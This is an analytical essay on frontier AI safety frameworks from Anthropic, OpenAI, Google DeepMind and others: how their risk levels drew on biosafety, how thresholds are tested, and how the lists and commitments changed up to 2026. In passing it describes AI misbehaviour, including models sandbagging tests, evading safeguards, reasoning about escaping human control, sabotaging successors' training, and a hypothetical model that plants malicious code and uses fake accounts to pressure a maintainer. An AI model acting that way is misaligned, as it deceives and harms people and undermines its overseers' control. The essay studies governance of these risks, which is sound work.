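In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) described its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) as "modeled loosely" on biosafety levels. ASL-1 is for systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because it could give some information about biological weapons but not reliably enough to be useful. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model.

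Anthropic's framework borrowed ordered levels from biosafety, along with the practice of attaching safeguards to each level and keeping those from the levels below. At AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic had to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them. It also could not release the model until expert testers had tried and failed to get help from it in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic would pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what the safeguards could handle.

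The comparison with biology works better for storage than for release. A laboratory tries to keep a microbe in, whereas Anthropic trains a model to sell access to it, so it needed a second set of "deployment measures" for which the laboratory manual offered little guidance. When Anthropic announced the policy, it gave customers a comparison with the testing of cars and aircraft before sale, which is closer to the conformity assessments in the EU AI Act.

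Anthropic acknowledged that the highest biosafety levels include pathogens that exist today, while its higher AI Safety Levels (ASLs) describe systems nobody had built. It therefore could not base those levels on known agents, as biosafety does. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objects that biosafety stops at level 4 but the AI levels have no top, so a company could keep postponing strict measures to some vague future level. Anthropic's promise to define each level before it trained models at the level below partly addresses this objection. But the company would still write each definition itself, when a strict one could delay its next model.

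Established tests were missing too. Anthropic called its evaluations "fundamentally difficult" and said that experts disagreed about which threats were realistic.

The foreword to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* states that the agencies don't intend it as regulation, so the lack of an outside authority is a smaller difference than it first appears. But more than 200 scientists and other professionals helped prepare that edition, and a laboratory that follows it doesn't define level 3 for itself, whereas Anthropic wrote its own levels, designed the tests with outside advice, and judged the results. Kasirzadeh worries about false negatives, in which a developer rates a dangerous model too low, and suggests outside panels and financial penalties tied to the accuracy of the rating.

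Anthropic could also have kept biosafety's attention to circumstances, but an ASL describes a model's underlying abilities, whatever people use it for. A biosafety assessor would have asked much more about who was using the model and how. Anthropic had a good reason to focus on abilities, because a thief could remove a model's safety training for less than 1% of what the model cost to train, so the intended use offers little protection against a stolen copy. But as a result, a model has the same level whether it writes software or acts as a friend to teenagers. Testers do have to check each way of offering the model, such as letting customers retrain it, but they look only for catastrophic misuse.

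Biosafety seems to have supplied the layout more than the list of dangers. The laboratory manual is mostly about accidental infection, with a section on theft and deliberate misuse, while Anthropic's main concerns were misuse and models acting on their own. Anthropic credited the idea of a responsible scaling policy to ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, not to biologists.

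### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) in May. OpenAI rated a model as low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories, and Google DeepMind defined seven "critical capability levels" across four domains, so neither company gave a model one overall level. The commentary *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* describes a substantial philosophical difference between grading single abilities and Anthropic's broader levels, though in practice one dangerous ability was enough to put a model at ASL-3.

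In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk domains | Misuse, including CBRN and cyberattacks; autonomy and self-replication | Cybersecurity; CBRN; persuasion; model autonomy | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine-learning research |
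| A threshold for weapons | The model substantially raises the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks (ASL-3) | The model gives people with basic training enough help to create a CBRN threat (high) | The model significantly helps a non-expert to develop a known biological threat |
| When to test | At every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | As often as needed, including at any rise of more than twofold | Aim: at every sixfold rise, and after every three months of fine-tuning |
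| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training; don't release | Don't release if the risk is still high; don't develop further if it is still critical | Pause release or development, or add other measures, such as more precise tests |
| Who decides | The board approves changes to the policy after consulting a trust; a designated officer reports to both | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from an internal group; the board can overrule | Not specified |

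OpenAI's framework avoided two weaknesses of Canada's questionnaire. A high rating in any one category triggered the restrictions, so low scores elsewhere couldn't offset it. Its planned scorecard also showed each risk before and after safeguards, instead of merging the two into one number. Google DeepMind described several levels of security and of protection against misuse but had not yet decided which level each threshold required.

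### How a worry becomes a test

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) shows how to construct one, starting from the worry that a model could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

The first step is to describe the ability precisely. In this example, the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The next step is to imagine an experiment that would show whether the model has this ability. Researchers would ask capable people without specialist training to make such a weapon, give half of them the model, and see which half did better.

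Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless microbe. They can have a human expert play the model in a chat, see where beginners need the most help, and write test questions about those points. Or they can give the model a biology quiz, which was the most common kind of test in 2024 because it is quick and cheap.

Quizzes are better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. If a model can't answer the questions, it almost certainly couldn't guide someone through the whole project, provided the testers made a serious effort to get its best performance. If it answers them well, the testers have learned much less, since a textbook also contains many of the answers. A quiz score is also only a proxy for capability, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls an "imperfect proxy for risk".

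The last step is to add a margin. Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for tests that would give warning at one-sixth of the compute at which a dangerous ability would appear. If the ability would appear at 600 units, the test should trigger at 100. A model that shows no warning at 99 units would next be tested at 396, which would trigger the warning before the model reached 600. If the margin were only threefold, a test that triggers at 100 units would correspond to danger at 300, and the test at 396 would come too late. The calculation depends on the testers guessing correctly how the ability grows with compute.

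Anthropic set an equally cautious pass mark for its autonomy test. The test listed five sample tasks, such as adding a feature to an existing piece of software or hiding an unwanted behaviour in another model. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, which means three of the five. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If it is equally good at all five tasks and the results are independent, it has a 77% chance of passing three or more and so reaching the threshold. Anthropic set the pass mark this low because it expected that developers could easily improve such a model.

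### Why a weapon is easier to test for than a habit

These steps work best when the danger has a clear end point. Two testers watching a volunteer try to grow the harmless microbe would agree on whether it grew. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires such agreement for a good threshold. It also recommends starting with a few defined scenarios, because a complete model of the risks would be extremely difficult to build. That is sensible for a new field, but the scenarios people can define first will often be the ones with a clear end point.

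Persuasion is a less definite harm. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) lists several of its dangers, including the loss of trust in elections and a model manipulating its developer's staff. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these commitments, proposes a threshold based on the cost of changing a person's vote or opinion, because it is particularly easy to define and test. A campaign that spends $100,000 on advertising and changes 1,000 votes pays $100 a vote. If a chatbot did it for $5 a vote, testers could record a twentyfold reduction in cost, but they would not have measured whether voters still trusted the election result.

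OpenAI came close to addressing companion chatbots. One of its sample tests for persuasion involves long-term conversations with a "digital 'friend'", and compares an AI friend with a human one. The test measures whether the friend changes people's political beliefs, so a teenager who talked to it every night but kept the same opinions would not affect the score.

Collective harms also fall outside the method, because developers test one model at a time. Kasirzadeh points out that several models could each stay below a threshold but exceed it together, for example if an attacker combines help from two models that both passed. The slow effects of automating many kinds of work might also add up to a catastrophe that no single system caused. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact, but concedes that the results might not carry over to the real world.

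It is possible to test for gradual change. Google DeepMind set one threshold at a model that could significantly speed up AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. That is a rate, and someone had to choose the number. A developer could also set a threshold for dependence, such as the share of regular users who try to cut down for a month and fail. The figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but Anthropic adopted death and damage figures to define a catastrophe, and Kasirzadeh makes the same complaint about those.

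### Inherited or chosen?

The developers say they chose their domains by severity. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind's early research found future models most likely to pose severe risks in the framework's four domains. OpenAI said it had looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" needed for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. Anthropic limited its policy to events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

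Karnofsky's figures support severity as the explanation for including biological weapons. The COVID-19 pandemic cost trillions of dollars, and an engineered disease could be worse. Severity also explains why the lists omit most fraud. Karnofsky excludes it because banks would improve their defences after the first incidents, which would limit the damage. Two of the domains, programs that rent their own computers and programs that do AI research, have no obvious precedent in weapons control or computer security, so somebody must have added them deliberately.

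Other features look inherited. CBRN is a category from defence planning, and a list based only on severity would hardly treat a radiological weapon as the equal of a pandemic. OpenAI measured biological threats against the CDC's existing classes of dangerous agents, and defined cybersecurity risk in the field's traditional terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Anthropic's early sketch of security for ASL-4 included the kind of secure rooms that intelligence agencies use. But Google DeepMind split up the CBRN category, setting thresholds only for biology and leaving chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, which it said it already tested for, as candidates for a later version.

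The inclusion of cyberattacks is harder to explain by severity alone. Karnofsky cites an estimate of $10 billion for NotPetya, an unusually destructive attack in 2017, a small fraction of what the pandemic cost. He considers the case for cyber thresholds plausible but probably weaker than the case for some of the others, yet all three companies included them. The companies may have feared future attacks on power and water supplies, which past losses don't capture. They also already employed security engineers, and the field had exercises that could serve as tests. OpenAI gave practical reasons for how it grouped the risks, such as being able to use specialists in each field.

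The companies' agreement is weak evidence that each arrived at the same list independently. OpenAI's framework acknowledged the policies others had published. Anthropic linked its policy to "responsible capability scaling", an approach the British government was promoting, and Google DeepMind built on the same approach. OpenAI had also settled its list before it finished its framework. Its update for the UK's 2023 AI summit already named all four areas, as did a statement to the US Senate by Aleksander Madry, the head of its Preparedness team. Karnofsky observed that the companies had explained little about how they chose their thresholds, though he didn't blame them, since thorough research might have taken years.

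Anthropic was the most candid about another reason, testability. It focused its tests on the catastrophes it thought would arise first and "for which we expect to be able to design reasonable assessments". Under the second condition, even a grave danger could have to wait if nobody knew how to test for it.

Anthropic's definition of catastrophe had a similar effect. The damage had to be "directly caused" by a model, and a footnote described broader social processes as important but outside the policy's scope. If a companion chatbot had 100 million users and, through lost sleep and neglected health, led to one extra death a year for every 50,000 of them, it would contribute to 2,000 deaths a year, which is within the range Anthropic had in mind. But the chatbot would be only an indirect cause of each death, and a trial with 10,000 users would expect to see 0.2 extra deaths in a year, far too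 few to notice. These numbers are invented, and the real effect might be zero. The example shows only that slow harms can meet a minimum number of deaths and still be excluded by the requirement of direct causation.

Severity therefore explains well why the frameworks cover biological weapons, but it doesn't explain well why they omit large, slow harms. Difficulty of measurement explains that omission better than inheritance from biosafety does, because a biosafety assessor would at least have asked how people use the system. Money may also have mattered. Anthropic assured customers that its policy would not change current uses of Claude, and it could not have done so if the policy had limited how long people talk to a chatbot. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI also committed to pausing development if safeguards weren't ready, which could cost them far more than such a limit.

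### Where the two kinds of assessment meet

The frameworks left out most of what impact assessments cover, and set no thresholds for unequal treatment, wrongful refusals or the misuse of personal data. Canada's questionnaire, the EU's privacy and rights assessments and New York's hiring audits have no specific question about whether a system could help someone build a weapon. Both omissions are largely reasonable. A program that sorts benefit claims can't design a virus, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind presented their frameworks as additions to other work, which for Anthropic included work on bias, misinformation and privacy.

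The additions differed in force, however. If a model crossed a threshold for biological weapons, Anthropic promised to stop until it had the right safeguards. For the ordinary risks of an ASL-2 model, it promised to publish a description of the model, set rules for users, provide a channel for reporting problems and filter harmful requests. The policy would not have stopped the release of a model found to treat women's CVs unfairly.

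Neither the chatbot company nor the developer whose model it rents checks for dependence on a companion chatbot. The developer tests for weapons and self-replication, while the chatbot company fills in its privacy form. OpenAI's framework offered a way to add missing risks, since staff had to keep looking for "unknown unknowns" and could propose new categories in a monthly report. But a new category had to concern catastrophic risk, and OpenAI later moved persuasion out of the framework, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

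## Which risks the frontier frameworks cover, and how that has changed

By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) graded all twelve for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each criterion from 0% (the framework never mentions it) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores. They graded only the published text, so a company could lose marks for work it hadn't described or gain marks for promises it wouldn't keep. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

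### Known risks and unknown ones

Scores for covering known risks ranged from 10% for Cohere to 63% for OpenAI, and half of the companies got 18% or less. Each score is the average of two grades, one for the risks the company lists and one for explaining what it left out. Google DeepMind got 75% for its list and 10% for its explanation, an average of about 43%. Five companies got zero for explanation.

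The companies scored worse on finding risks that nobody has listed yet. Nine of the twelve got 0%. Amazon got 10%, and G42 and NVIDIA got 7%, for hints that their testers might come across something new. OpenAI's 2023 framework had assigned staff to look for new categories of risk, but Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the version they graded.

SaferAI's criteria are also a template. They suggest four domains of known risk: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation and loss of control. NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination among its four risks, but its list scored 25%, the same as Meta's list of two. The scores therefore measure how well a company covers the usual frontier risks, and are little help in judging whether those are the right ones. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall.

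The grades contain some evidence about borrowing. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 74% for information security but only 40% for safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams could draw on established practice in cybersecurity, while safeguards for AI had no equivalent. Measures against loss of control, which have the least to borrow from, had a median score of 6%. But companies don't always borrow when a good model exists. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and most of the AI companies' frameworks still mention neither.

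### What the twelve lists have in common

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, summarise frameworks from the same twelve companies. Counting the risks in their summary gives this picture:

| Risk | Companies that list it | Exceptions and details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | All but Cohere |
| Cyberattacks or malware | 11 | All but Naver; Anthropic was still assessing this risk |
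| Autonomous AI, automated AI research or loss of control | 9 | All but Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 3 | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and G42 |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 | NVIDIA and Cohere |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1 | Cohere |

Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks put less emphasis on some prominent risks, such as unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent. Their report has chapters on jobs and human autonomy, but no company in their summary lists either as a risk. The report has also narrowed its scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, while the 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most capable models and leaves the rest to bodies such as a new UN panel. These experts had no product to sell, so commercial incentives can't be the only reason for a short list of risks.

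Cohere explained unusually clearly that it left out radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considered research on their likelihood immature. Its attention to discrimination may reflect its customers, since a business that uses a model to make decisions about people can face a discrimination claim.

### Persuasion leaves OpenAI's list and comes back

OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion, but the 15 April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* reduced the tracked categories to three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said under the old policy that it would not release a model above medium, so a rating one level higher could have blocked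 a release.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes the change as a "sharper focus" on the risks that matter most. As The Decoder points out, the company now tracks a risk only if it meets all five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. A teenager's growing dependence on a companion chatbot would probably fail two of these, even if it were severe, because nobody has a good measure of it, and it develops over months and may be reversible.

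Measurability doesn't fully explain why OpenAI removed persuasion, though. OpenAI had been rating its models for persuasion, so it had some way to measure it. When it removed persuasion, it also created "research categories" for dangers it didn't yet know how to test well, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately underperform in tests, and it could have put persuasion there. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI did not explain which criteria the excluded dangers failed.

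Experts disagreed about the update. Fortune reported that some praised its clearer categories and new attention to self-replication and evading safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risks, and warned that its list of changes was incomplete.

Thirteen months later, on 28 May 2026, OpenAI brought persuasion back in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference, alongside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. OpenAI sets out three tiers of risk for each of the other categories but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring people's use of a model after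 release will catch influence operations better than testing the model beforehand.

That argument is reasonable, because a propaganda campaign depends on many accounts and a real audience, and testers have neither. It also helps separate two of the explanations for gaps in assessments, since a legal duty was apparently enough to get manipulation back on a list but not to produce a threshold for it.

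### Longer lists and looser commitments

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in version 3.0, released in September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Both companies were looking at much the same technology, so their different conclusions suggest that neither the severity of the danger nor a common template determined whether they covered this risk.

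Version 3.0 also covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and in particular the possibility that a model reasons about how to escape human control. OpenAI covers related dangers in its research categories, and xAI and Naver list loss of control. Biosafety has no counterpart to this, since microbes don't hide their abilities from the laboratory. The lists therefore now include risks that the companies couldn't have copied from biosafety.

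A framework can cover more risks and still make weaker commitments. Stelling and colleagues compared version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework with the previous version. The earlier version set a threshold at a model that substantially sped up AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024, while the new one refers only to "historical rates". The company also merged two cyber thresholds into one, and allowed itself to justify a release partly by showing that the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If every company did this, each could cite the others' models to justify its own releases while the total risk rose.

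In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI promised steps it "would" take. The final version, in August, changed these to steps it "may" take and removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

### Anthropic gives up its safety levels

Anthropic made the largest change. Its 2023 policy assigned each model an AI Safety Level, modelled on laboratory containment levels. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records how the company gradually abandoned that system. In October 2024 it stopped assigning levels to models and used them only for sets of safeguards. In March 2025 it withdrew its promise to define each level before training models at the level below, because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Version 3.0, which took effect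 on 24 February 2026, stopped defining levels for future models. Anthropic still uses the term for protections it already has, but considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" for abilities that no model has yet shown.

A borrowed layout can therefore be fairly easy to discard. Anthropic could rewrite its own template with its board's approval, whereas the EU's questionnaire for rights assessments has to follow the headings in a statute.

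Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly released models, and internal models if they pose much greater risks of sabotage or automating research. Anthropic must explain how it chose the catastrophic risks it assessed, present evidence of what each model can do and tends to do, describe the safeguards, and estimate the remaining risk. It must then say whether the benefits justify that risk. If its case depends on competitors being just as dangerous, it must also compare itself with them and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

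Under the old policy, a model that crossed a set threshold needed specified safeguards. In a Risk Report, Anthropic makes an argument, and its chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the argument is good enough. The report is closer to an environmental impact statement, except that opponents can sue over a poor impact statement. Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if a model could automate AI research and Anthropic withholds information from the published version that a reader would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the trust that helps oversee Anthropic has also been able to request a review.

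### Did the old requirements distort safety work?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the redesign, argued that they did. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, it would have needed protection against thieves backed by a government. Karnofsky saw no way to build that in time without pausing development, possibly for years. Staff therefore had a strong reason to find that no model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky had felt this pressure but didn't think staff had made unreasonable decisions. Karnofsky also worried that the effort to prevent theft of model weights had taken attention away from many small security improvements that would help against other attacks.

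However, Karnofsky credited the same policy with Anthropic's strong defences against users who try to trick its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. He believed the company would not have built them without a written requirement.

This is unusually direct evidence that a template can steer attention, because Karnofsky watched a company work under one. The requirements affected what busy people worked on, for better and for worse. But Karnofsky was defending a redesign, and a requirement Anthropic had invented itself might have had the same effect. The emphasis on preventing weight theft seems the most likely to have been borrowed, since biosafety levels are meant to contain dangerous material.

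Critics saw the new version as a retreat. Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which implied it would pause if it had to. Version 3.0 removed that language and made protection against government-backed thieves a recommendation for the whole industry. Some people said Anthropic had let them believe the original promise was firmer than it was.

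Williams and Freund share some of these concerns in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research group GovAI. They expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and worry that other companies will use it as an excuse. But they came to view the policy more favorably as they studied it. The old promise had an escape clause in case competitors went ahead without similar safeguards, and the two had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Anthropic kept its existing protections, and no other leading developer explained its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. Williams and Freund concluded that an honest policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, though they noted that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework".

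The critics are right that Anthropic promised less about future models, but it also agreed to disclose more, as Williams and Freund point out. Disclosure is a good replacement for a promise only if some reader can act on it. Anthropic could state in a Risk Report that the danger is unacceptably high and that it will proceed anyway, and nothing in the policy would stop the release.

Three companies dropped risk thresholds or categories when their models were near or past the limits. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework removed the threshold. OpenAI had earlier dropped persuasion when its models were one step below the limit, and xAI had dropped its numerical limits after a model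 exceeded one of them.

Incentives could explain the pattern, since a limit doesn't constrain a company until a model gets close to it. Ordinary learning could also explain it, because developers find out whether a threshold makes sense when they try to apply it. The cases differ in relevant ways. Anthropic explained its reasons at length and had already published a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6, whereas Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for xAI's changes.

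### The risks in Anthropic's current policy

Version 3.0 also changed the list of risks. It added sabotage, in which a model with access to important systems might, for example, manipulate the training of its successors. It divided chemical and biological weapons into known and novel ones. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as references to cyberattacks, which the previous version listed as under assessment. Anthropic gives no reason for the removals in the policy. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may now think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If so, it broke up CBRN, an inherited category, by considering how severe each part was.

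The case for dropping cyberattacks from a framework soon looked weaker. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities, the highest rating in its framework, in Astra, a model it was about to finish. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July, still has no cyber threshold. Anthropic can restrict cyber misuse through its other policies, but this one doesn't require it to report on the danger.

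Even a danger that everyone agrees to include can be hard to define, as the threshold for automated research shows. Anthropic has revised it twice since February. One way for a model to cross it is to double the pace of AI progress. If developers would normally achieve a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Version 3.4 adds that a steady pace doesn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It kept the category anyway, so a risk that is hard to measure can still make the list if a company considers it severe enough.

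### From company policy to law

The companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily, and legislators then adopted the format. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Williams and Freund name New York's RAISE Act as another law that builds on the companies' frameworks.

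| Risk | SB 53 | EU Code | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | CBRN | CBRN | Biological, chemical | CBRN | Biological, chemical |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manipulation | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI beyond human control | Yes | Yes | Self-improvement; other dangers as research categories | Misalignment; automated AI research | Sabotage; automated research |
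| Discrimination, privacy | No | Not among the four named risks | No | No | No |

The legal lists closely resemble the companies' own. Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity, which holds that organisations help define the rules that govern them, would predict this. But the severity of the risks would also explain some of the resemblance, since legislators who worry about mass deaths will think of weapons too. The AI Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include serious effects on public health and fundamental rights, but OpenAI's document for complying with the Code names only four categories and defines tiers for three.

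The laws do lower the bar for severity. The risks OpenAI says it must cover include those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Anthropic's 2023 policy started at thousands of deaths. An attack that killed 60 people would count under the newer definition but not under the older one. The words "single incident" still leave out slow harms. In the invented example of a companion chatbot that contributes to 2,000 deaths a year, each death would be a separate incident.

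Companies have responded by writing separate documents to comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) calls its older framework the "foundation" of its approach and uses the new one to explain how it complies. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, and says its main policy isn't meant to cover every legal duty. A regulator can therefore add a risk to the compliance document without making it a priority in the company's own policy. A law that fines companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less, for example by writing "may" instead of "will".

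### A small incident and the frameworks' categories

Suppose an outside organisation tests the cyber skills of one of Anthropic's models, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submits malicious code to a real software project, then creates fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer rejects the code, and it does no damage.

Such an incident would not cross a threshold in Anthropic's policy, even though it seems to fit several categories, since it would involve a cyberattack, manipulation and a model doing something nobody wanted. Version 3.4 has no category for cyberattacks or manipulation. Its category for misaligned AI concerns sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe", and harm to one software project falls far short of that. A Risk Report would be a natural place to discuss the incident,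 since Anthropic has to present evidence there about how its models tend to behave.

OpenAI's categories would do only slightly better if the model were OpenAI's own. Its definition of loss of control includes acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. Planting malicious code isn't on that list, and pressuring a maintainer is extortion only in some circumstances. The tiers mostly describe what a model can do. A model in the second tier, for instance, can hide flaws in software well enough to pass expert review. An assessor could use the tiers to judge how skilled a model is, but not how readily it would use its skills against a stranger.

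The frameworks were written to address catastrophes, and nobody in this example gets hurt. But a threshold for catastrophe is a poor way to notice early warnings. Deceiving one maintainer is a small version of the behaviour that Anthropic's sabotage category exists to prevent, and it is much easier to study than the large version.

Biosafety's step-by-step review, which asks who does the work, where, and what could go wrong, would help more here than its levels. In this exercise, one thing that could go wrong is that a model without its cyber safeguards could reach real people's computers. None of the company frameworks requires an outside tester to ask these questions, and Anthropic's original levels, which rated only abilities, would not have prompted a tester to ask them either.
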